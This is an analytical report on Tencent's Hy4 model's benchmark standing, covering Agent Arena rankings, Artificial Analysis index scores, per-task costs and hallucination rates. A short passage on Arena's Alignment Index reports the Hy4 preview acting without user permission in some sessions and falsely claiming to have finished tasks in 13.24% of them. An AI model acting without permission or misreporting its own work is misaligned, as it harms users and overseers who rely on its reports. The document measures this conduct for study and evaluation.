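Arena calculates a 95% confidence interval for every score, but 凤凰网 doesn't give one for Hy4. We can make a rough estimate if we assume that one session in ten contains usable feedback for each of the three signals that depend on the user. The Bash signal has more data, since about 41% of sessions on the site run Bash commands. With 12,000 sessions, the margin of error for the overall score would then be about one point in either direction. Hy4's rise from +4.7% to +5.4% and its move from 14th to 13th place could easily be due to chance.

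### First, fifth and thirteenth

Headlines about Hy4's placement used three rankings. Hy4 was first among Chinese models and 13th among all models. Tencent was fifth among laboratories, and the only Chinese one in the top five. If a laboratory's rank depends on its best model, the 12 entries above Hy4 came from four laboratories. Arena lists some models several times, once for each reasoning-effort setting, so fewer than 12 distinct models may have been ahead of Hy4.

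爱范儿's *实测腾讯 Hy4 flash* (2026) lists three closed models ahead of Hy4, namely GPT-6 Sol (Max), Claude Opus 5 (Max) and Claude Fable 5 (High). Hy4 was 13th, so these must be the models directly above it. Claude Fable 5 (High) and Claude Opus 5 (Max) had been second and third among the models in Arena's cost comparison of 13 August, so by this measure Hy4 was roughly three months behind the leaders.

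The strongest closed models were much further ahead. In a table from shortly before Hy4's launch, Arena gave Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra (Max) +15.15% and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) +13.72%.

爱范儿 also wrote on 16 November that Hy4 had become the top open model, but Tencent did not release the weights until four days later. On 6 November Arena still labelled Hy4 proprietary and expected it to compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro for the open lead if Tencent released the weights. Hy4 was already ahead of every other Chinese model, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the known entries above it were closed, so it would have taken first place among open models on the day of the release if nothing else had changed.

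The Agent Arena result is better evidence for Tencent's claim than Tencent's own launch table, because Arena chose the test conditions. It also conflicts with Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on Artificial Analysis's general index. Kimi's advantage on difficult science questions may make little noticeable difference when users ask for a web page or a travel plan.

### Cost and the Pareto frontier

Hy4's median cost was $0.57 per task on 6 November, against about $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max). Arena calculates the cost of each session because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it takes more steps or needs more corrections. A session can also cost little because the user gave up after one bad answer.

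A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both score and cost and better on at least one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is not on it, because Hy4 scored higher at 39% of the cost. Hy4 is on the frontier, but this is less impressive when compared with the nearest models on it. In Arena's pre-launch table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored +5.13% at $0.19 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) scored +13.72% at $0.75.

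Hy4 therefore cost three times as much as DeepSeek's model for a lead of about 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 18 cents more than Hy4 and scored eight points higher. The scores are from slightly different dates, so the baseline may have moved a little, but not enough to close an eight-point gap. DeepSeek's model is also open, so people who need downloadable weights had a cheaper option of similar quality.

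### What real sessions add, and what they distort

Benchmark tasks normally come with complete instructions, but users often work out what they want along the way. Arena found that most users hand over a whole job in the first message, then take back some control when they see the result. Fixed tests rarely measure how well a model adapts to this. Hy4's above-average steerability is consistent with 智东西's experience with the penguin mascot.

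The work is also more varied than in any single benchmark. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were code writing, 10.8% research and 10.6% planning. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. But people are less likely to upload confidential files to a public test site, so the sample probably contains too little of the corporate work that Tencent built Hy4 for.

Random assignment makes the users of different models similar at the start of a session, but those who stay long enough to click a button can still differ. For example, in 100 sessions, one model might satisfy 40 users, who all click approve, while 10 click disapprove and 50 leave without clicking. In another 100 sessions, a second model might satisfy 50 users, who all click approve, while 20 click disapprove and 30 leave without clicking. The second model helped more people, but its approval rate among those who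 clicked is 71%, compared with 80% for the first. Arena limits this bias by using several signals, including failed commands, which do not depend on whether anyone clicks.

Arena may also switch to another model mid-session when a response is likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user, but if the original model still gets credit for the finished task, unreliable models will rank too high.

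Users cannot penalise mistakes they don't notice, either. Arena's separate Alignment Index covers some of these mistakes by measuring how often a model acts without permission, attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, or claims to have finished when it hasn't. In October the Hy4 preview scored 78.5, fifth in the world and first in China, according to 字母榜's *坐在马化腾身旁的姚顺雨，拿到中国第一* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol led with 87.9.

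The preview acted without permission in 1.47% of sessions, the lowest rate among Chinese laboratories. It falsely claimed to have finished in 13.24% of sessions, while the average was about 10% and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 2.34%. Some of the preview's approvals in Agent Arena may therefore have come from users who believed these false claims. On 17 November, Arena revised the Alignment Index so that judge models from several laboratories read each sampled session in full. This raised most models' failure rates, so the preview's October numbers can't be used to predict how the final Hy4 would do.

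### The ranking after November's changes

Arena rebuilt the main ranking on 18 November. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's announcements, Arena dropped the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely invent tools. On the early November numbers, this would raise Hy4 from +4.7% to +6.1%. A rival that also had +4.7%, but an average tool hallucination score, would rise to about +5.9%, so the change gave Hy4 little advantage. Arena also tied the scores to a fixed set of established models, so that a model's score doesn't fall just because better ones join.

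The new scores are on a different scale, where most models fall between about 1,000 and 1,500. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, which covers 69 entries and more than a million sessions, gives Hy4 a score of 1,203. Hy4 was outside the top 15, whose lowest score was 1,229, but it was still on the Pareto frontier.

| Model on the Coding Index | Score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
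| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | $8.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Medium) | 1,232 | $0.80 |
| Hy4 | 1,203 | $0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) | 1,190 | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Max) | 1,127 | $0.20 |

Claude Fable 5.2 costs 60 times as much per task as Hy4, so few people would be choosing between the two. GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort is the closer competitor, scoring only 13 points lower for 40% of the price. Hy4's lead over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looks more certain in coding than overall. Qwen4-Max ranked 21st and Kimi K3.1 Pro 24th, but Hy4's score alone is not enough to tell whether it ranked above them.

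Hy4's 13th place overall was probably out of date by December. At least six of the top 15 entries on the Coding Index joined Agent Arena after 6 November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If all six also ranked above Hy4 overall, Hy4 would have dropped to 19th or lower. It also had new competitors for its lead among Chinese models. Releasebot lists GLM-5.4 (Max) as added on 2 December and MiniMax-M4 on 3 December.

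Arena's other leaderboards mostly use votes, in which a user picks the better of two answers from anonymous models. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which gives each AI model a strength. An AI model with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). In one type of battle, Arena found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company's model. It now corrects for both biases in its text, vision, search and document rankings.

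The Hy4 preview joined the vote-based web development ranking on 27 August. The final Hy4 joined Image-to-WebDev, the version in which models work from a picture, on 19 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) joined the same day, so users can now judge the two models' visual work under the same conditions.

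## Artificial Analysis: a composite index and the cost per task

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives every model the same tasks and combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. 数智奔流 reported on 12 November that Hy4 scored 35. That put Tencent second among Chinese laboratories, behind Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

### Nine tests in one score

Hy4's score comes from version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, eight days before Tencent announced the model. The current edition, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the score.

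| Category | Test | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% |
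| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The index is a weighted sum of test scores, Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the model's score on test *i* and *w*ᵢ is the test's weight. The total can hide large differences between categories. For example, Mistral Large 4 has 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science, according to a gallery of models by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka.

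AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks. The model gets files such as spreadsheets, interview transcripts and Slack exports, and might have to write a market analysis for the board. It works without internet access and can take up to 500 turns. Judge models check the result against a list of criteria and compare it with other models' work, separately for quality of analysis and for presentation.

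These judgments produce an Elo rating, as in chess, which the index converts to a score of (Elo − 500)/2000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with 1,812, or about 66%. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the overall index score.

In two other knowledge-work tests, a model can score zero on a task for a single failure. In AutomationBench-AA, a model carries out a workflow across simulated business programs and scores zero if it breaks any "guardrail", a condition that held at the start and must still hold at the end. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, so a model that meets each criterion 90% of the time would pass only about a quarter of the tasks if its errors were independent. The best model passed 33%.

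The science tests are just as demanding. Terminal-Bench-Science has the model carry out research workflows at a command line. CritPt poses research-level physics problems, and the index leaves out 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts. HLE-Diamond is a corrected selection from Humanity's Last Exam. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and correct answers count for 10% of the index and avoiding false ones for 5%.

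Artificial Analysis gives the models instructions but no solved examples, and averages the scores from repeated attempts instead of taking the best. It runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value, and lets them write as many tokens as the developer allows. Hy4 is therefore not tested with settings chosen to suit a rival. Several of the tests run in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness, so Hy4 loses the advantage of WorkBuddy in those.

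The index consists mainly of text tests in English, though a few tests include images. Hy4's new vision capability therefore adds little to its score, and its knowledge of Chinese, which was among the base model's strengths, adds nothing.

### Hy4 and its rivals

The table gives the date of each score because Artificial Analysis keeps adding models and updating its tests. The October scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

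| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 | 27 October |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 | 27 October |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 | 27 October |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | – | 27 October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | – | 12 November |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | – | 27 October |
| Hy4 | 35 | $0.78 | 12 November |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | about $8 | 12 November |
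| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 | 27 October |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (max) | 32 | – | 27 October |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 32 | – | 27 October |

Hy4 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek and GLM, one point behind Anthropic's smaller model, and 23 points behind its larger one. The Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 later reported a score of 33 for DeepSeek's model, which may reflect the update to version 5.0.1.

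Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came out too late to be ranked on either date. But Tencent ranked second among Chinese laboratories on 12 November, so no Qwen model in the ranking that day could have scored above 35.

The index is imprecise because its heavily weighted tests contain few tasks. If Hy4 solves about a third of the tasks on the tests without published results, the standard error of its total score is roughly 1.5 points. Its lead of two or three points over DeepSeek could therefore be luck, but Kimi's 11-point lead over Hy4 is too large to be luck.

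Whether Kimi's weights are open affects Tencent's claim to be a leading open-source developer. Artificial Analysis marked them as "not yet released" in October, but 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Moonshot AI had promised to release them by 4 November. If Moonshot AI met that date, Hy4 was never the highest-scoring open model on this index.

Scores from before 27 October cannot show how much Hy4 improved on the preview, because they are on an older scale. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), published in August, reports a score of 61 for Grok 4.6. Its successor, Grok 4.7, scores 35 on version 5 because the tests are harder. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) shows the newer model beating Grok 4.6 on all seven benchmarks in the company's own comparison and describes it as the company's most capable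 model for coding and knowledge work. Any score the preview received at its launch in August was also on the old scale, and Artificial Analysis' *Hy3*, the page for the previous generation, shows no score on the new one.

Open models lost more than closed ones when the index moved from version 4.3 to version 5. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from three points to 12. Harder tasks are a better explanation than open models having trained on more public test questions. Such training would help less now that private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, but the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both in the public 40%.

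### Which tests hold Hy4 back

数智奔流 gives two components of Hy4's score. Hy4 got 31% on FrontierCode 2.0, which adds 4.7 points to the total. On AA-Omniscience, when Hy4 did not know the answer, it gave a false one 89% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. The remaining 11% adds about 0.6 points out of a possible five.

The two components make up 20% of the index, so the other 80% must supply almost 30 points, an average score of 37%. False answers lower Hy4's score, but they are not its main problem. Halving its rate of false answers, with nothing else changed, would raise its total by just over two points.

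More of Kimi K3.1 Pro's components are public.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best model in October | Points added to Kimi's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 6.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 34% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | 5.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 45% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | 4.5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.5% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 37% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 3.7 |

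Hy4 gains 0.8 points on Kimi from FrontierCode, so Kimi must lead by almost 12 points on the remaining tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably accounts for much of that lead, since Kimi beat even the US models there. But even if Hy4 had failed every Terminal-Bench task, about five points of Kimi's lead would have to come from other tests.

Science is the most likely source of the rest. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored below 10%. If Hy4 does about as well on it as DeepSeek's model, Kimi gains about three points on that test alone. This would fit Tencent's admission that Hy4 lags in frontier mathematics, but only Hy4's full component scores could confirm it.

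### Why Agent Arena ranks Hy4 above Kimi

Hy4 ranked above Kimi K3.1 Pro in Agent Arena in early November. The best-supported explanation is that Arena and the Intelligence Index test different tasks. Science makes up a quarter of the index, while Arena's users mostly want help with tasks such as code, research and planning. Arena sessions also average about 16 tool calls, while a model may take 500 turns on one Briefcase task. Staying accurate for hours helps a model much more on the index than in Arena.

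Kimi's best result is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical work at the command line, so its lead extends beyond physics problems that few users would ask about. Hy4's better result on FrontierCode is closer to what Arena found.

Reasoning effort can greatly change an index score. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 29. Hy4 could have lost points on the index if Artificial Analysis ran it below its highest setting, but 数智奔流 does not name the setting. Low effort does not explain Kimi's weaker result on Arena, because Arena ran Kimi at its maximum setting.

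Cost cannot explain the reversal directly, because neither the Intelligence Index nor Arena's net improvement score includes it. Kimi cost about two and a half times as much per Arena task as Hy4, based on the medians that 凤凰网 reported. The higher cost may reflect Kimi working longer on each task, which would help on hard tests but make little difference to users with simpler requests.

Differences in grading probably explain part of this. Arena's users can overlook a wrong fact, while the index checks facts against an answer key and runs tests on code. This should favour Hy4 in Arena, because it often gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The effect on the index is limited, however. Hy4's low score for avoiding false answers can account for at most 4.5 points of Kimi's lead, and only if Kimi gave no false answers.

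Model judges matter most in Briefcase, where each panel has one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This mix should prevent bias toward any one company's models, though all three judges might share a bias that puts Chinese models, including both Kimi and Hy4, at a disadvantage.

The two rankings also disagree less than their order suggests. Hy4's Arena score had a margin of error of about one point in either direction, and its lead over Kimi there may have been small. Kimi's lead on the index is far too large to be due to chance.

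### How a task comes to cost $0.78

Artificial Analysis put the cost of an average task at about $0.78 in the week of Hy4's release. The company calculates such figures by pricing all the tokens a model used on each test, dividing by the number of tasks, and weighting the result by the test's share of the index, according to its *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Hy3*. Short questions lower the average. If the questions in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which make up 25% of the index, cost almost nothing, the other tasks average about $1.04.

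Tencent kept Hy4's list prices the same as the preview's. A million tokens cost 6 yuan as new input, 0.3 yuan as cached input and 18 yuan as output, which includes the model's reasoning. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $0.86, $0.04 and $2.57.

Cached input is by far the largest category of tokens in agentic work because the harness resends the whole session at every turn. If each turn adds *k* tokens, a session of *n* turns sends *k*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input. On Briefcase, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 (max) about 103, so the formula predicts 3.7 times as much input for Opus. Artificial Analysis measured about four times as much, 2 billion tokens against 0.5 billion.

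These counts must be totals for the whole test, because 53 turns within Grok's context window could not use 500 million tokens. Grok 4.6 therefore read an average of about 5.5 million tokens per task over 91 tasks. Each request repeats the earlier conversation and adds some new text. If every turn adds the same amount, new text makes up 2/(*n* + 1) of the input over a session of *n* turns. With 53 turns, a perfect cache would cover the other 96%.

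A hypothetical task of similar size shows how a task could cost $0.78 with Hy4, and what the same tokens would cost with Grok 4.7. The Grok column assumes that cached tokens cost the same as for Grok 4.6, since SpaceXAI says it didn't change the price.

| Tokens | Amount | Hy4 at list price | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 5.90 million | $0.25 | $2.95 |
| New input | 0.31 million | $0.27 | $0.62 |
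| Output | 0.10 million | $0.26 | $0.60 |
| Total | 6.31 million | $0.78 | $4.17 |

Hy4's cost per task depends heavily on caching. If the cache covered 80% of the input instead of 95%, the same task would cost $1.53. Artificial Analysis uses live measurements of a model's cache hit rate, not the rate from the test run, so Hy4's cost per task can change even if the model and its prices do not.

Hy4 tends to overthink, but halving its output in the example would save only 13 cents, about a sixth of the total cost. Taking fewer turns would save more, because each turn resends the earlier ones. Long reasoning can still be expensive if the harness keeps it in the session and resends it.

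### Ten times cheaper than Grok, but not than Opus

According to 数智奔流, Grok 4.7 costs roughly ten times as much per task as Hy4 for the same score of 35. Grok's prices for new input and output, $2 and $6 per million tokens, are only 2.3 times Hy4's. Cached input differs more, at $0.50 per million tokens for Grok and about $0.04 for Hy4. In the invented task, prices alone make Grok 5.4 times as expensive, so it would have to use nearly twice as many tokens as Hy4 to cost ten times as much.

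That is plausible. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that in independent testing the model wrote far more output per task than Grok 4.6, which roughly doubled its cost at the highest reasoning effort although the price per token stayed the same.

However, Grok 4.7 is an unusually expensive model to compare with Hy4. Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort also scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task, and Hy4 costs only about 20% less. GPT-6.1 Terra (max), one of the ten highest-scoring models in October, cost $0.96 per task.

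GPT-6.1 Sol may be cheaper than Hy4 at the same score. Sol scores 55 at maximum effort for $1.27 per task, and its scores span 20 points across the effort settings, so it should score about 35 at the lowest. Opus costs a tenth as much at low effort as at maximum. If Sol's cost fell by the same factor, it would match Hy4's score for about 13 cents per task.

Hy4's cost may also go up. Tencent Cloud is charging half the list price for new input and output until 31 December 2026, and it is unclear whether Artificial Analysis used the discounted prices. If it did, each task could cost up to $1.56 in January 2027, more than Opus at low effort. The weights are available, so anyone can run Hy4 on their own hardware, where the cost depends on the price of the servers and how busy they are.

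The $0.78 is not comparable with the $0.57 in Agent Arena either. Arena reports a median, which a few very long sessions hardly affect, while Artificial Analysis reports a weighted mean. Artificial Analysis also gives every model the same fixed tests, so a model can't look cheap because users gave up on it early. This makes its figure better for comparing the cost of models.

### Other composite indexes

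Epoch AI's Capabilities Index could serve as a check on Artificial Analysis's index, but Hy4 has no confirmed score on it. Epoch's index estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so the models do not all need results on the same benchmarks. An Epoch AI table of models from the spring lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 149.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9, on a scale unrelated to Artificial Analysis's.

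Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index in October, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Comparing the preview and the final Hy4 on that index would measure Tencent's progress since August much better than comparing their scores from two versions of the Intelligence Index.

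## False answers: why one test reports 7% and another 89%

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Tencent reports a hallucination rate of 7.2% for Hy4, while 数智奔流 reports 89% on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. Both numbers can be right because they are percentages of different things. Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only from the questions that the model didn't get right, and the model has to answer from memory. Tencent's number probably covers all answers, including ones that Hy4 wrote using web search.

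### What Artificial Analysis counts

AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as business, law, health, science and software engineering. A question might ask for the year an appeal court decided a little-known case. The model must answer without tools or multiple-choice options. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then compares the reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

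If *C*, *I*, *P* and *N* are the numbers of replies with each of these grades, the three published measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C*/(*C* + *I* + *P* + *N*) | 100% |
| Hallucination rate | *I*/(*I* + *P* + *N*) | 0% |
| Net score | 100 × (*C* − *I*)/(*C* + *I* + *P* + *N*) | 100 |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted that it didn't know. The formula only approximates this, because it treats a model that learned a wrong date from an inaccurate website the same as one that invents a date, although only the second is guessing.

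When it launched the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they reward correct answers and do not penalise wrong ones. On such a benchmark, a guess with probability *p* of being right gains *p* points on average. On the net score it gains *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so guessing raises the score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Training that rewarded Hy4 for attempting every question would explain its 89%, though other causes are possible.

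The test is large enough that chance matters little here. If Hy4 got 40% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is calculated from the other 1,800, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Leaked questions don't seem to be a serious problem either. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991.

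### What Tencent counts

Tencent's number is much harder to interpret. In its launch announcement, Tencent reported that the hallucination rate in "internal evaluations" fell from 12.95% for the preview to 7.2% for Hy4, and that errors "caused by unsupported assumptions" fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. The announcement does not define either rate, describe the tasks or state whether the model could search the web.

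Hy4 probably had a search tool, or at least a set of documents to search, because Tencent presents the numbers as a result of its work on search for financial and other office tasks. That work trained Hy4 to find recent information, combine several sources and check that the facts agree.

A model makes an unsupported assumption if, for example, a user asks for a company's profit without naming a year and the model picks one without saying so. The preview's rate of these errors, 23.1%, was higher than its overall hallucination rate, so they can't be one type of hallucination measured on the same answers. Tencent may have counted them separately or used other tasks. The 23.1% may also be a share of the hallucinations rather than of all answers. In that case, unsupported assumptions would have affected 3.0% of the preview's answers and 0.4% of Hy4's, a much smaller improvement than the published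 percentages suggest.

The size of the test is also unknown. If the hallucination rate is a simple share of answers, the smallest test that could produce 12.95% has 139 answers, 18 of them false. Hy4's 7.2% would then be 10 false answers, and chance could explain the difference of eight. On a test with 1,000 answers, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates.

Tencent reported a similar improvement for the previous generation. Hy3's hallucination rate fell from 12.5% in the preview to 5.4% in the final version, 凤凰网科技 reported in July. The final Hy4's reported rate is higher than that of the much smaller Hy3, probably because Tencent changed the test, so its rates should not be compared across generations.

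In both generations, the preview's rate was about 13% and the final version's was about half that. This may reflect real progress each time. But if Tencent builds its tests partly from tasks the preview failed, the next version would look better even without progress, because a model that fails a task once will sometimes pass it on another attempt.

### One model with both rates

A hypothetical example can show how the two rates are compatible. A model is asked 1,000 questions to answer from memory. It gets 400 right, answers 534 wrongly and declines 66. Artificial Analysis's formula divides the 534 wrong answers by the 600 questions the model didn't get right, which gives a hallucination rate of 89%, but only 53.4% of all its replies are false.

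Now the same model answers the same questions with web search, and finds the right answer to 519 of the 600 it didn't know. It guesses as readily as before on the remaining 81, answering 72 wrongly and declining nine.

| Hypothetical test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 400 | 534 | 66 | 53.4% | 89% |
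| With web search | 919 | 72 | 9 | 7.2% | 89% |

The second row contains both published rates. With search, the model lacks the right answer less often, but when it does lack it, it is no more likely to abstain. Easier questions would have the same effect, so the example shows that the rates are compatible, but not that Tencent arrived at 7.2% this way.

The example also shows that Artificial Analysis's formula can give a model a higher hallucination rate when the model improves. Suppose the model without search learns the answers to exactly the 66 questions it had declined, and its answers to the other questions stay the same. It now gets 466 right and still gets 534 wrong, so it is more useful, but its hallucination rate rises from 89% to 100%. Readers therefore need to consider the rate together with accuracy or the net score.

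Search helps only if the model uses it. In the example, the model looked up everything it didn't know. If it instead trusted its memory on 150 of those 600 questions, and search worked as well as before on the rest, it would give about 188 false answers, and the error rate would be 19% instead of 7.2%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models with low hallucination rates may be particularly well suited to using tools, even when they know less, because they can tell which questions to look up. A high hallucination rate like Hy4's may therefore be a weakness even with search, unless the harness makes the model search every time.

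### Is 89% unusual?

Hy4's rate is high compared with those of the best closed models, but one of the most knowledgeable models is closer to it than you might expect. The table shows the leaders on AA-Omniscience v1.1 shortly before Hy4's launch. Numbers marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the other published numbers using the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
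|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | at most 66% | at most about 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most about 48% | 4% | at most 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but it gave false answers to roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Because there were few such questions, it answered only about 22% of all questions falsely. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but it didn't correctly answer at least half the questions, mostly because it declined or gave only part of the answer.

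数智奔流 does not give Hy4's accuracy or net score. A model with a hallucination rate of 89% needs to get more than 47% of the questions right to have a net score above zero. If Hy4 got 40% right, it would score −13, and more than half of its replies would be false. That is well over twice Fable's share, although the two hallucination rates are only 20 points apart. The base model's 57.2% on SimpleQA doesn't help much in estimating Hy4's accuracy, because when Artificial Analysis made version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy.

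It is less clear whether Hy4 is unusual among open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both had AA-Omniscience results in October as part of their Intelligence Index scores, but neither was among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Command A+ was third with 14%, so their rates were probably somewhere between 14% and 100%. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came out after that ranking.

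Rates near Hy4's were not unusual a year earlier, even for a leading closed model. Jackson and colleagues measured 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 64% for Grok 4, both with an accuracy of 39%. Only three models had a positive net score when the test launched. The questions have since changed, so these older rates are not exactly comparable with Hy4's 89%. Still, the comparison suggests that frequent guessing is a common weakness that some developers have since reduced, and that Tencent has more of it left to fix than Google.

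Hy4 guesses less readily on Tencent's open mathematics problems, where only 9.5% of the solutions it presented as complete were wrong, probably because a model can check a proof but not a remembered date. The 9.5% is a share of claimed solutions only, so it is not directly comparable with either hallucination rate.

### Which rate matters for which use

The 89% matters most to people who use Hy4 without search. A company might run the model on a server with no internet connection and ask it about case law, drug doses or the functions of a programming library. When Hy4 lacks the information to answer, it will usually answer anyway. The company could reduce the problem by having the model consult the company's own reference documents for every factual question.

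Tencent's 7.2% is more relevant to someone who uses Hy4 with search for office work, if that work resembles Tencent's tasks. Even at that rate, a report that relies on 20 answers has a 78% chance of containing at least one false answer, assuming the rate applies to each answer and the errors are independent.

Neither rate reflects how much harm an error does. A wrong founding year in a company profile and a wrong debt figure in a credit assessment would each count as one false answer.

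AA-Omniscience also doesn't measure whether a model stays faithful to material it is given, and Tencent describes its own test too briefly to tell whether it does. 数智奔流 found an error of this type when it gave Hy4 a cluttered picture of a fictional inn and asked for a numbered inventory. Hy4 drew 67 numbered boxes on the picture and listed the objects in a table. Box 52 was around a copper bell and box 53 around a vine, but the table listed 53 as a bell and 52 as a hanging ornament. Hy4 had apparently recognised the bell but given it the wrong number. Neither better factual knowledge nor a web search would have prevented this.

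For text, Artificial Analysis's version of the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark comes closer to this problem. It has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. According to Artificial Analysis, graders check each piece of work against the source documents, and work with a material hallucination scores zero even if it meets every other criterion. For a law firm that wants Hy4 to summarise contracts, a result on this benchmark would be more useful than either the 7.2% or the 89%.
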